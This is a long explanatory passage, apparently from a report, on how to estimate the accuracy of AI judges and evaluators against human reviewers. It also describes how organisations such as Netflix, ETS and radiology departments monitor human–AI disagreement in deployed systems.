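Spending the whole budget on disputed items would miss the errors that the evaluator and the reviewer share. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator and a reviewer each pass or fail the same 1,000 items. Both are right on 880, only the evaluator is wrong on 40, only the reviewer is wrong on 50, and both are wrong on 30.

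| How the company scores the readers | Evaluator's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the reviewer as always right | 91% | 100% |
| Settles the 90 disputes and treats agreements as correct | 96% | 95% |
| Finds the correct verdict for every item | 93% | 92% |

Settling only the disputes shows correctly that the evaluator is one point ahead. But it overstates both readers' accuracy by three points, which is the share of items that both got wrong. Specialists in medical testing call this method discrepant analysis and have long criticised it for this reason.

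The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreed items too. Zeltzer and colleagues did this with 85 visits, each representing about three visits. Li and colleagues checked only 20 items on which both judges matched the label. The adjudicator confirmed 18 and was undecided on two, but even a sample of 20 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

A check can be lopsided in other ways. The researchers in the code-auditing study checked every report that their AI judge had accepted and found one mistake. They did not check every report it had rejected, although both of its mistakes in the sample of 50 were wrongful rejections.

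### Human agreement as a yardstick

When there is no reference, researchers often ask whether an AI judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for a judge that decides whether chatbots break rules such as those against flattering users or posing as human. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether further training had made a model's explanations more harmful. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify how chatbots respond when users challenge them, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used several to score attempts at scientific discovery.

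| Study | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, whether the chatbot kept its claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, memorisation score | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |

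Agreement between people is a useful yardstick because it allows for the difficulty of the task. An evaluator's kappa of 0.52 is reasonable if two people reached only 0.54. But an accurate evaluator can fall short of this yardstick while an inaccurate one meets it. Suppose two annotators are each wrong on 10% of items, including 6% that both get wrong because they misunderstand the same rule. They agree with each other on 92% of items. An evaluator that is always right agrees with each of them on only 90%, while one that makes only their shared mistakes agrees with each on 96%.

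The two figures may also measure different things. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the kappa of 0.72 is the agreement between two annotators who labelled 200 cases separately. They then settled their differences by discussion, and the judge's 0.66 is its agreement with the settled labels. A settled label is usually more reliable than one person's first opinion, so it is easier for a good judge to match. If two annotators are each wrong on 10% of items and err independently, they agree on 82%. A judge compared with perfect settled labels could be wrong on 18% of items and still have the same agreement rate.

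A high overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement on a single rule. In their second check, Huang and colleagues had people label 20 replies for each of nine rules. On flattery, people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them only 70% of the time, and judges from OpenAI and Google only 65%. The sample is small, but the pattern is worrying because the three AI judges agreed well with each other on flattery in the main evaluation, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82, so a second AI judge would mostly have confirmed the first one's judgments.

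The judge can be wrong even on cases where people agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, it matched only 44.9% of the labels on which both people had agreed when it had to choose among four outcomes for the chatbot's claim. With the outcomes merged into "kept" and "dropped", it matched 85.2%. The judge was thus fairly reliable on the broad question but not on the finer one. Its kappa was close to the human figure and did not reveal this difference.

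High agreement can also hide missed errors when errors are rare. When asked to choose the better sentence, the models in the English part of Tang and Qu's study agreed with the human majority on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the labels that most people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%. Only 19 of the 348 labels lacked majority support, so a program that accepted every label would have agreed with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs without catching any of those 19.

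These misses mattered because the benchmark is meant to test language models. The researchers found that the good pairs an AI validator wrongly flagged were also unusually hard for ten other models. Removing every pair the validator flagged raised those models' average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, because it removed questions that people could answer but the models could not.

### The alternative annotator test

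A company that wants an AI to replace human annotators can formally test the AI against them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test for items that the same group of people have all labelled. For each item, the test checks whether the model or one of the annotators comes closer to the other annotators' labels.

Suppose that over 100 items annotator A comes closer on 15, the model on 12, and they tie on 73. A does at least as well as the model on 88% of items, and the model does at least as well as A on 85%, a difference of three percentage points in A's favour. Because the model is cheaper, the test allows it to be worse by up to 15 points in this example. The model "wins" against A if the difference is significantly below that margin, as it is here (p is about 0.01). The test repeats the comparison for every other annotator, and the model passes if it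 wins against at least half of the annotators. A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than every person in the group.

In many datasets, different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such datasets. It draws several human labels for each item, say three, and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares agreement within the original and mixed sets, and repeats this for many random samples of the items. By default, the model passes if including its labels raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. If agreement among people is 0.60 on a chance-corrected scale, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement in the mixed set has to stay above 0.56.

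Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for a result. The researchers recommend the test only where people agree at least fairly well, because otherwise there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve.

In simulations where people made random mistakes, this version was better than earlier tests at distinguishing models that were more accurate than people from models that were less accurate. But real annotators may share mistakes. Because both tests use people's labels as the standard, a model that avoids a shared mistake scores worse than one that copies it. Passing shows that a model can stand in for an annotator, which may be all a company needs, but it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are correct.

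### Estimating accuracy from the verdicts alone

Latent-class models treat the correct verdict as hidden and estimate each reader's accuracy from the pattern of verdicts. This requires, among other things, at least as many independent figures as unknowns. With two readers and pass-or-fail verdicts, there are five unknowns (the base rate and each reader's sensitivity and specificity). The records supply only three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible pairs of verdicts must add up to 100%.

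In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how a second group of items with a different base rate can solve this. The second group adds three figures but only one unknown, which makes six figures and six unknowns. Adding a third reader instead gives seven of each.

Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, can handle many readers and more than two categories. It usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. From these verdicts, it estimates how often each reader confuses one category with another, then recalculates the probable verdicts, giving more weight to readers who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

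A simple case shows how disagreement rates can reveal error rates. Suppose an evaluator and two reviewers are each as accurate on sound items as on defective ones, and their errors are independent. The evaluator's error rate a then follows from three disagreement rates:

(1 − 2a)² = (1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂) / (1 − 2d₃)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the evaluator's disagreement rates with the two reviewers, and d₃ is the reviewers' rate with each other. If the evaluator disagrees with each reviewer on 14% of items and the reviewers disagree with each other on 18%, we can calculate without an answer key that the evaluator's error rate is 5% and each reviewer's is 10%.

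The formula works only if the readers' errors are independent. Suppose the reviewers are still wrong on 10% of items each, but on 6% they are both wrong because they learned the same mistaken rule. They then disagree on only 8% of items, while the evaluator still disagrees with each of them on 14%. The formula now gives an error rate of 10.7% for the evaluator and 4.2% for the reviewers. The evaluator is more accurate than the reviewers, but its estimated error rate is more than twice theirs because their shared mistakes count as agreement.

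The same thing can happen to a person in a group with two AI judges. The leading AI models that Hossain and colleagues tested had strongly correlated errors, so a latent-class model could treat their shared mistakes as correct and count the person's correct answers as errors. More complex statistical models allow for correlated errors, but they have more unknowns and need further assumptions or some items whose correct answers are already settled.

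Hui and Walter's method also assumes that each reader's accuracy is the same in both groups. Routine Pap slides and slides from HPV-positive women have the different base rates the method needs, but the English screening pilot suggests that staff read slides differently when they know the HPV result. A company should therefore determine the correct answers for a random sample of items and compare them with the method's estimates before relying on those estimates.

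### Questions with more than one defensible verdict

Adjudication can also show that neither reader was wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, six of the ten undecided JudgeBench items had two acceptable answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) attributes such cases to unclear items, unclear criteria or principled disagreement among raters. It also finds that the way researchers ask for ratings affects how an AI judge scores.

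For example, ten raters must choose between pass and fail. Six choose pass, so pass becomes the official label, and an evaluator that chooses fail is counted as wrong. If the form instead let the same raters, with the same opinions, mark every verdict they considered reasonable, perhaps eight would accept pass and seven would accept fail. Most raters would then accept the evaluator's verdict.

Clarifying the grading rule settles some of these disputes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge graded answers to legal questions. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, but accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the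 rule against overstatement more strictly. Whoever writes the grading rules can decide whether an incomplete or slightly exaggerated answer passes. Until then, such a disagreement shows a difference in strictness rather than a mistake.

Other questions remain open even when carefully worded. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared people's and models' readings of court opinions and dissents, and allowed the answer "hard to say". Every model chose this answer more often when people split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three people differed. Many of the disagreements seemed to arise because a model avoided a definite answer, not because it reached the opposite one. Counting "hard to say" against "yes" as a full error would therefore exaggerate the disagreement.

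People sometimes split on a question that isn't open, because some raters are careless. Blind re-rating of old items can also help identify these cases. If each rater gives the same verdict as before, the raters probably hold different views. If they often switch, the split is mostly noise, and more ratings or better training should reduce it.

### Whether the person's verdict should stand

Letting the human verdict stand has good reasons behind it. A physician who signs a report is responsible for it and can be asked to explain it, while an AI evaluator can't be held responsible in this way. Somebody also has to decide the case now, often long before an outcome or a panel could settle it. Keeping the human verdict is also more cautious, because a single AI evaluator's blind spot can affect every item.

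Omar and colleagues note that many uses, such as rating the quality of a response, have no ground truth, and human judgement defines the correct label. It would be odd to tell speakers of Quebec French that they are wrong about which sentences sound right to them. But this argument gives authority to speakers as a group rather than to the one who reviewed the item. In Tang and Qu's data, when a single person rejected a label, the other speakers usually sided against that person.

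The opposing view is that a disagreement should not count as anyone's error until someone settles it. Otherwise, cases where the evaluator is right and its reviewers are wrong count as the evaluator's errors, and its measured error rate can never fall below the rate of such cases. Developers who try to lower it further will end up teaching the evaluator to copy the reviewers' mistakes. The distortion can be large, as in the HaluEval disputes, where nearly all of the "errors" that both AI judges made were faults in the labels.

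These positions are compatible because the first is mainly about which verdict takes effect, while the second is about who is recorded as having made the error. A company can act on the reviewer's verdict immediately and list the disagreement as unresolved. It can then determine the correct verdict for a random sample of disputes and a sample of agreements, and use only those results to judge the evaluator and the reviewers. For questions of taste or policy, the reference should be the verdict of a panel of the people whose judgement counts.

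The company should not leave disputes open merely because the answers might be embarrassing. Suppose it has 100 disputes, settles 40 of its own choosing, and finds that the evaluator was wrong in 10. The evaluator could have been wrong in anywhere from 10 to 70 of the 100, so reporting that it was wrong in a quarter of disputes would be misleading. If the company had chosen the 40 at random, a quarter would be a fair estimate, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

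## Disagreement monitoring in deployed AI systems

Some organisations already track how often people disagree with an AI system in everyday use. They must decide which items people review, who reviews them, what triggers an alert and what happens after one. These choices determine which failures the disagreement rate can reveal.

### Netflix's weekly sample

Netflix shows some members a sentence explaining a recommendation, for example that a holiday romance resembles a film they have watched. A language model writes these sentences and AI judges check them before anyone sees them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes three judges, each with its own pass-or-fail criterion. When a judge rejects an explanation, its reason goes back to the writing model, which can rewrite the explanation up to three times. Netflix drops any explanation that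 still fails. In a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and more than 75% eventually passed.

Each week people check about 300 explanations, including some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that Netflix dropped. They can therefore find both bad explanations that a judge passed and good ones that it rejected, whereas a pathologist sees few of the slides that a cytotechnologist passes. Netflix keeps the proportions of the three groups the same each week so that it can compare the results, but calculating an overall error rate would still require weighting the groups.

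At least three raters label each explanation, and their majority verdict is the reference. Netflix measures what share of the bad explanations a judge rejects and what share of the good ones it passes. It also measures how often the judge rejects a bad explanation for the same reason as the raters. An ordinary disagreement rate does not count a rejection for the wrong reason as an error, but such a rejection would lead the writing model to try to fix the wrong fault. Another AI model checks whether two reasons match, and it agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs.

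Other programmes compare only the verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests of AI agents in which a person and an AI judge each decide whether the agent passed. If the person finds that the agent partly carried out a malicious task and the judge finds that it finished the task, both verdicts are "fail" and count as agreement. The calculation also leaves out tasks that the person marked "NA", which are often hard to assess. The discrepancy rate therefore covers mainly the easier tasks, and it can be low even when the person and the judge disagree about what the agent did.

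### A threshold that depends on the raters

Netflix scores the judge and each rater against the same majority verdict. An alert goes off if the judge's score on any measure is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. The standard deviation is calculated from the raters' scores, so the threshold changes every week. The table gives three invented weeks, in which each rater's score is the share of bad explanations they caught.

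| Week | Raters' scores | Average | Standard deviation | Alert if the judge is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 94%, 95%, 96% | 95% | 1 point | 93% |
| Hard items | 75%, 85%, 95% | 85% | 10 points | 65% |
| One careless rater | 65%, 95%, 95% | 85% | 17 points | 50% |

The moving threshold prevents unnecessary alerts when the items are hard for people too. With a fixed threshold of 90%, the judge would probably set off an alert in the second week even if it did as well as the average rater. But the moving threshold can also hide a serious fault. In the third week, the items are no harder than in the first, but one careless rater lowers the threshold, so a judge that misses almost half of the bad explanations doesn't set off an alert.

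Three raters are also too few to measure the spread reliably. If the true standard deviation is three points, the judge should be allowed to score up to six points below the average. With three raters, chance alone would reduce this allowance to less than two points in about one week in ten, and raise it to more than nine points just as often. Netflix could steady the threshold by combining the spread from several weeks. It could also set a minimum score that the judge must always reach, and treat an unusually large spread between raters as a separate warning.

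The comparison slightly favours the raters, because each rater's vote helps to decide the majority. If three raters are each right on 90% of items and err independently, each matches the majority on 91% of items. An equally accurate judge matches it on 88%. This makes the rule a little stricter, but in a week with a careless rater the effect is far too small to offset the wider allowance.

Netflix applies the rule separately to newly added titles because they are the most likely to involve something unfamiliar to a judge. The sample is weighted toward new titles but may still include few bad explanations for them. If there are only ten, each one the judge misses lowers its score by ten points.

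After an alert, Netflix would revise the judge's instructions using the latest human labels. A person would have to approve the new version, and Netflix would keep the old one in case the new one turned out worse. Netflix has not yet needed this procedure in live use, because the judges stayed within the limits in every week of the test, on both new and old titles. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rule would catch a failing judge. Netflix could test this by running a deliberately weakened judge on the same weekly samples.

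The people who read the explanations found problems that the figures did not show. Some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultures. Others were acceptable or not depending on how confidently the model had phrased them. Still others met every criterion but were confusing. The raters and the judges work from the same guidelines, so when the guidelines allow a bad explanation, both pass it and no disagreement appears. Netflix's writing experts responded by revising the guidelines, which changes the standard for both. The raters' comments may therefore be as useful as their verdicts.

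Netflix also tracks how many explanations pass on the first attempt, and treats a lasting fall as a sign that the writing model has got worse. The figure is useful because it needs no human labels, but the same fall would occur if the judge had become stricter. The weekly sample can distinguish these causes, since a stricter judge would reject more of the explanations that people consider good.

### When a disagreement calls in another reader

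Testing companies have long used disagreement to decide which essays need another human reader. ETS runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and scores its essays partly with a program called e-rater. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, described how ETS combined the scores as of 2015. A person and e-rater each scored an essay from 0 to 6. If the scores were within half a point of each other, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. If the two people differed by more than a point, a third person read it.

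Under this rule, e-rater's score was used to check the human reader's and never counted towards the result. Every essay was scored by both the human reader and e-rater, so ETS did not have to estimate disagreement from a sample.

In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the program, as if ETS had trained it on weaker test takers, to see what would happen if it went wrong. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores came closer to those that human readers alone would have given, probably because a second person read more of the essays. Under this rule, a fault in the program mostly costs money, and the increase in extra readings makes the fault easier to notice.

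*Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) compared six ways of calculating a result and argued for combining human and machine scores. According to Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, ETS now averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree; when they don't, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* confirms that e-rater scores the essays but gives no threshold for a disagreement.

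When scores are averaged, a small fault in the program can affect results without a second person being called in. For example, if the threshold is half a point and e-rater becomes half a point harsher on every essay, the averaged scores will fall, but some of the disagreements may still be too small to bring in a second person.

| e-rater's score minus the human score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
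| −1.5 | 0% | 5% |
| −1 | 5% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| +0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| +1 | 5% | 0% |

The share of essays that need a second human reader rises from 10% to 25%, which ETS would surely notice. But 70% of essays are within the threshold both before and after the change, and each of these loses a quarter of a point. Sending the disputed essays to another reader does not correct their scores. ETS would have to correct e-rater and score this 70% again.

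ETS researchers have compared e-rater with human readers by percentage agreement, correlation and the average difference between scores. In the example, the average difference moves from zero to −0.5, which shows that e-rater has become harsher relative to the human readers. The correlation doesn't change, because every essay keeps its place in e-rater's ranking, so a testing company that monitored only the correlation would miss the fault.

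The average difference would also change if the human readers had become more generous. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, argue for monitoring both the automated system and the human readers over time, since human readers also vary in severity and consistency. An anchor set can help show which has changed.

Tests differ in how much they rely on human scorers. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (2021) reports that, at the time, one person and a program scored every response in ETS's TOEFL, an English test, and a second person resolved their disagreements. The Duolingo English Test used only machines. Machine-only scoring is cheaper, but it produces no human–machine disagreements to monitor. The paper proposes a compromise in which people score a sample of responses,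 chosen partly using earlier patterns of human–machine agreement, and then a second sample to check the remaining machine scores.

### Radiology reports as a ready-made reference

Hospitals that use AI to read scans can compare its results with human verdicts with little extra work, because a radiologist writes a report on each scan anyway. In 2025 the American College of Radiology was offering participating hospitals such comparisons through a registry called Assess-AI. According to the College, hospitals submit the AI's results, the text of the radiologists' reports and details of the scans and patients. A language model extracts a verdict from each report, such as whether the patient has a brain haemorrhage, and the registry calculates how often that verdict matches the AI's.

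The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes monthly results that show a hospital's agreement rate for each AI product beside the national rate for the same product and task. If disagreements increase, staff can download the list of cases, match them to patient records inside the hospital's network and look for the cause. A new College standard for imaging AI advises practices to define in advance when they would stop using a product (American College of Radiology, 2026).

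National comparison is valuable to a hospital with one AI product, which has no second evaluator to compare it with. But the dashboard puts a 95% confidence interval around the national rate, which a hospital could easily misread. Suppose the national agreement rate is 95%, from 100,000 scans. If the interval reflects only the number of scans, it extends about 0.14 percentage points on either side, while a hospital with 500 scans a month has a margin of about 1.9 points on its own rate. Even if its AI worked as well as everyone else's, the hospital's rate would fall outside the national interval in about nine months out of ten. Control limits based on the hospital's own number of scans would be a better guide.

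The language model that reads the reports can also cause disagreements. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial brain haemorrhage detector's results on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals with what nine language models found in the radiologists' conclusions. Two radiologists then examined 1,726 of the reports, including every one where the product disagreed with the combined verdict of the language models.

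Even the radiologists couldn't tell from 236 of these reports (14%) whether the patient had a new haemorrhage. A conclusion such as "no change" is useless without the earlier report. The language models also sometimes mistook swelling or bleeding in the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. A disagreement could therefore come from the AI product, the radiologist or the model that read the report.

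The product's score depended on which language models read the reports. Flanders and colleagues scored the product with a correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted, although neither the product nor the radiologists had changed. Before a hospital replaces its report-reading model, it should run the old and new models on the same past reports. Otherwise it may mistake the difference between them for drift in the product.

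The radiologists could see the product's result when they wrote their reports, so some of the agreement may come from deference. The product and the reports disagreed on at most 5.8% of scans, since the 1,726 reviewed reports included all the disagreements. About 4.7% of scans showed a haemorrhage, so if the product had stopped flagging anything, it would have disagreed with the reports on roughly 4.7% of scans. Even this complete failure might not have raised the disagreement rate. A hospital should calculate the rate separately for scans that the radiologist reported as positive, where the same failure would push disagreement to 100%.

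### Failures that hospitals found by other means

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors its own AI programs, 17 of which were in use at the time. For four of the programs, radiologists can accept a result, send it for correction or reject it. These responses give the hospital something close to a disagreement rate.

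But a much simpler measure, the number of times each program ran per week, revealed the two most serious interruptions that Cook and colleagues report. One program maps nerve fibres in the brain and the other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Each usually ran about 30 times a week until its count fell to zero. In the first case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the program. In the second, a change to the hospital's computer systems had the same effect. A disagreement rate could not have revealed either failure because the programs had produced no results to compare.

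Responses can also be misleading. A sudden peak in responses to a program that measures body composition came from one new user, who wanted the results of a program that measures kidney stones and had responded to the wrong results by mistake. The hospital improved its training materials. If it had tracked only the percentage of results that radiologists accepted, it might have mistaken the user's error for a change in the program.

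*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists for British hospitals, describes a case in which a breast-screening AI failed after a software update to the mammography machine. The AI's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, tripled to nearly 50%. The AI hadn't changed, but the update had altered the images it received. The team set a new threshold for the updated images, and the recall rate returned to normal. Disagreement with radiologists would have risen too, but the AI's recall rate is available as soon as it has read the images, before radiologists finish their reports.

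In another case the AI itself, a program that measures lung nodules, received an update. Staff ran both versions on the same scans, and the versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. For about a fifth of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up. AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports a similar problem with AI that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. The new version gave systematically lower scores than the old one, which moved some patients into different risk categories. Radiologists mostly preferred the old version, and the hospital does not rely on the new one.

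Disagreement can also reveal mistakes by the radiologists. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 head scans, each read by two radiologists and three AI products. All five called 3,517 of the scans negative. Adjudicators examined the other 385 and confirmed a haemorrhage in 176. The AI products found 24 haemorrhages that the first radiologist missed. The second radiologist found 16 of these and missed the other eight.

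A hospital that used the first radiologist's report as the reference would have counted all 24 as false alarms by the AI. Investigating them would instead have revealed missed haemorrhages, which could help patients. Both radiologists missed eight of the 24, so a second human reading isn't always enough to settle a disagreement. The adjudicators did not examine the 3,517 scans that all five readers called negative, so the study couldn't detect any haemorrhages in those scans.

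### Deciding what to do about a change

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking how often the AI and radiologists disagree, and lets each hospital set its own thresholds. Its example is an AI that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. If disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two audits in a row, the hospital could review the affected cases and monitor the AI more closely until the cause is known. The hospital could also suspend the AI.

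Whether such a rise warrants that response depends on the number of X-rays in each audit. With 100, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily happen by chance. With 400, they would rise from 12 to 32, which would rarely happen by chance. A hospital with few cases can still review every disagreement, but it should be slow to conclude that the AI has changed.

The guidance recommends doing the first audit before clinicians can see the AI's results. Hospitals can then count the collapsed lungs that the AI found and the radiologist missed, without any risk that the radiologist was following the AI. Repeating the audit once the AI is in use can show whether people now find more of them. The College accepts that a hospital looking only for change over time may not need to settle every disagreement, provided it uses the same method each time. This saves a lot of work, but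 keeping the method the same doesn't prevent radiologists from gradually deferring to the AI.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for such a shift in a simulation at two groups of British hospitals. At each, four people accepted or rejected AI results on 180 chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Disagreement did not change at the first site, but at the second it fell from about 29% in the first session to 17% in the last, as estimated with a statistical model.

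The AI products received no updates during the study, and the X-rays were a random selection, so the fall probably came from the readers. The readers at the second site were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with time set aside. The trainees may have started to trust the AI too much, or they may have learned where it was reliable, in which case the fall was an improvement. Luis and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with and acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. No individual reader crossed the limits on a control chart, so the evidence for any change is modest.

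Planting AI errors in each session could have distinguished between the two explanations, because readers who were deferring too much would have rejected fewer of those errors as the weeks passed.

The researchers also lost part of the second site's data because the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they tried to retrieve it too late. A hospital that needs to investigate an alert or compare this year with last has to keep its records for much longer.

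Some systems build the response to an alert into the software. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform on which clinicians can rate any AI result. A negative rating opens a short list of reasons, which makes it easier to distinguish a wrong result from other problems, such as a poor image. If the AI breaches a preset limit, the platform tests it again without showing its results to clinicians. If the problem persists, the hospital goes back to the earlier version. This order is sensible because it protects patients while staff look for the cause. However, a hospital that relies on voluntary ratings will mostly learn about mistakes that clinicians noticed.

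Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes a monitor that needs no human verdict. It compares a haemorrhage detector with five other AI models and uses their agreement to estimate how far to trust each result. A hospital gets this estimate immediately, without needing a radiologist's report. But AI models often make the same mistakes, so hospitals would still need radiologists to check some of the scans on which all six agree.

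### When software selects the cells

If AI reports a scan as normal and no radiologist looks at it, the usual comparison between the AI's report and a radiologist's is impossible. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises this problem and suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. It argues that incident reports are an inadequate substitute because people report few of the faults in medical devices.

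Cytology has a less obvious version of the same problem. Software can photograph a Pap slide, pick out the cells that look most suspicious and show only those to the cytotechnologist, who still gives the verdict on every slide. If the software leaves out the abnormal cells, the cytotechnologist agrees with it and calls the slide negative without seeing the evidence against that verdict, and the pathologist never receives the slide.

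The table follows from the way slides move through a laboratory.

| What goes wrong | What happens next | Can a disagreement arise? |
|---|---|---|
| The software shows none of the abnormal cells | The cytotechnologist calls the slide negative | Only if someone later screens the whole slide |
| The software shows mildly abnormal cells but not the worst ones | The cytotechnologist calls the slide ASC-US and refers it | Yes, if the pathologist looks beyond the selected cells |
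| The software shows the abnormal cells, but the cytotechnologist dismisses them | The slide passes as negative | Yes, if the laboratory happens to recheck the slide |
| The software shows harmless cells that look suspicious | The cytotechnologist refers a normal slide | Yes, as a downgrade |

The failure in the first row does the most harm and is the hardest to detect. Comparing cytotechnologists with each other doesn't reveal it, because they all use the same software and miss the same lesions.

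American laboratories that use automated or partly automated screening must follow the manufacturer's instructions and still meet the usual federal requirements, including rechecking negative slides and comparing cytotechnologists' findings with pathologists'. How much the recheck reveals depends on what the second reviewer looks at.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a large laboratory screens slides with 1,000 lesions and misses 120 of them, 80 because the software fails to show the abnormal cells and 40 because cytotechnologists dismiss the cells it shows. A second person then rechecks a random tenth of the negative slides, which will include about 12 of the missed lesions. If they screen each whole slide and find every lesion, the laboratory correctly estimates that it missed about 120. If they see only the cells that the software selected, they can find only about four, and the laboratory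 estimates that it missed about 40. Rechecking more slides this way would not reveal the 80 lesions that the software missed.

At least part of the recheck should therefore cover the whole slide, without using the software's selection. This gives up some of the time that the software saves, but a laboratory can limit the extra time by doing it for a random part of the sample.

The required comparison between cytotechnologist and pathologist can also count software errors against the cytotechnologist. If the software never shows the worst cells and the pathologist upgrades the slide from ASC-US to HSIL, the disagreement counts against the cytotechnologist, who may have judged every displayed cell correctly. The laboratory can avoid this by saving the images that the software displayed and checking, after each upgrade, whether they included the decisive cells. The cytotechnologist needs feedback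 if they did, and the manufacturer needs it if they didn't.

The same check is worth making when a laboratory reviews the earlier negative slides of a patient who turns out to have HSIL or cancer. If the saved images show that the software repeatedly left out the same kind of cell, the laboratory can look for other women whose slides need rescreening.
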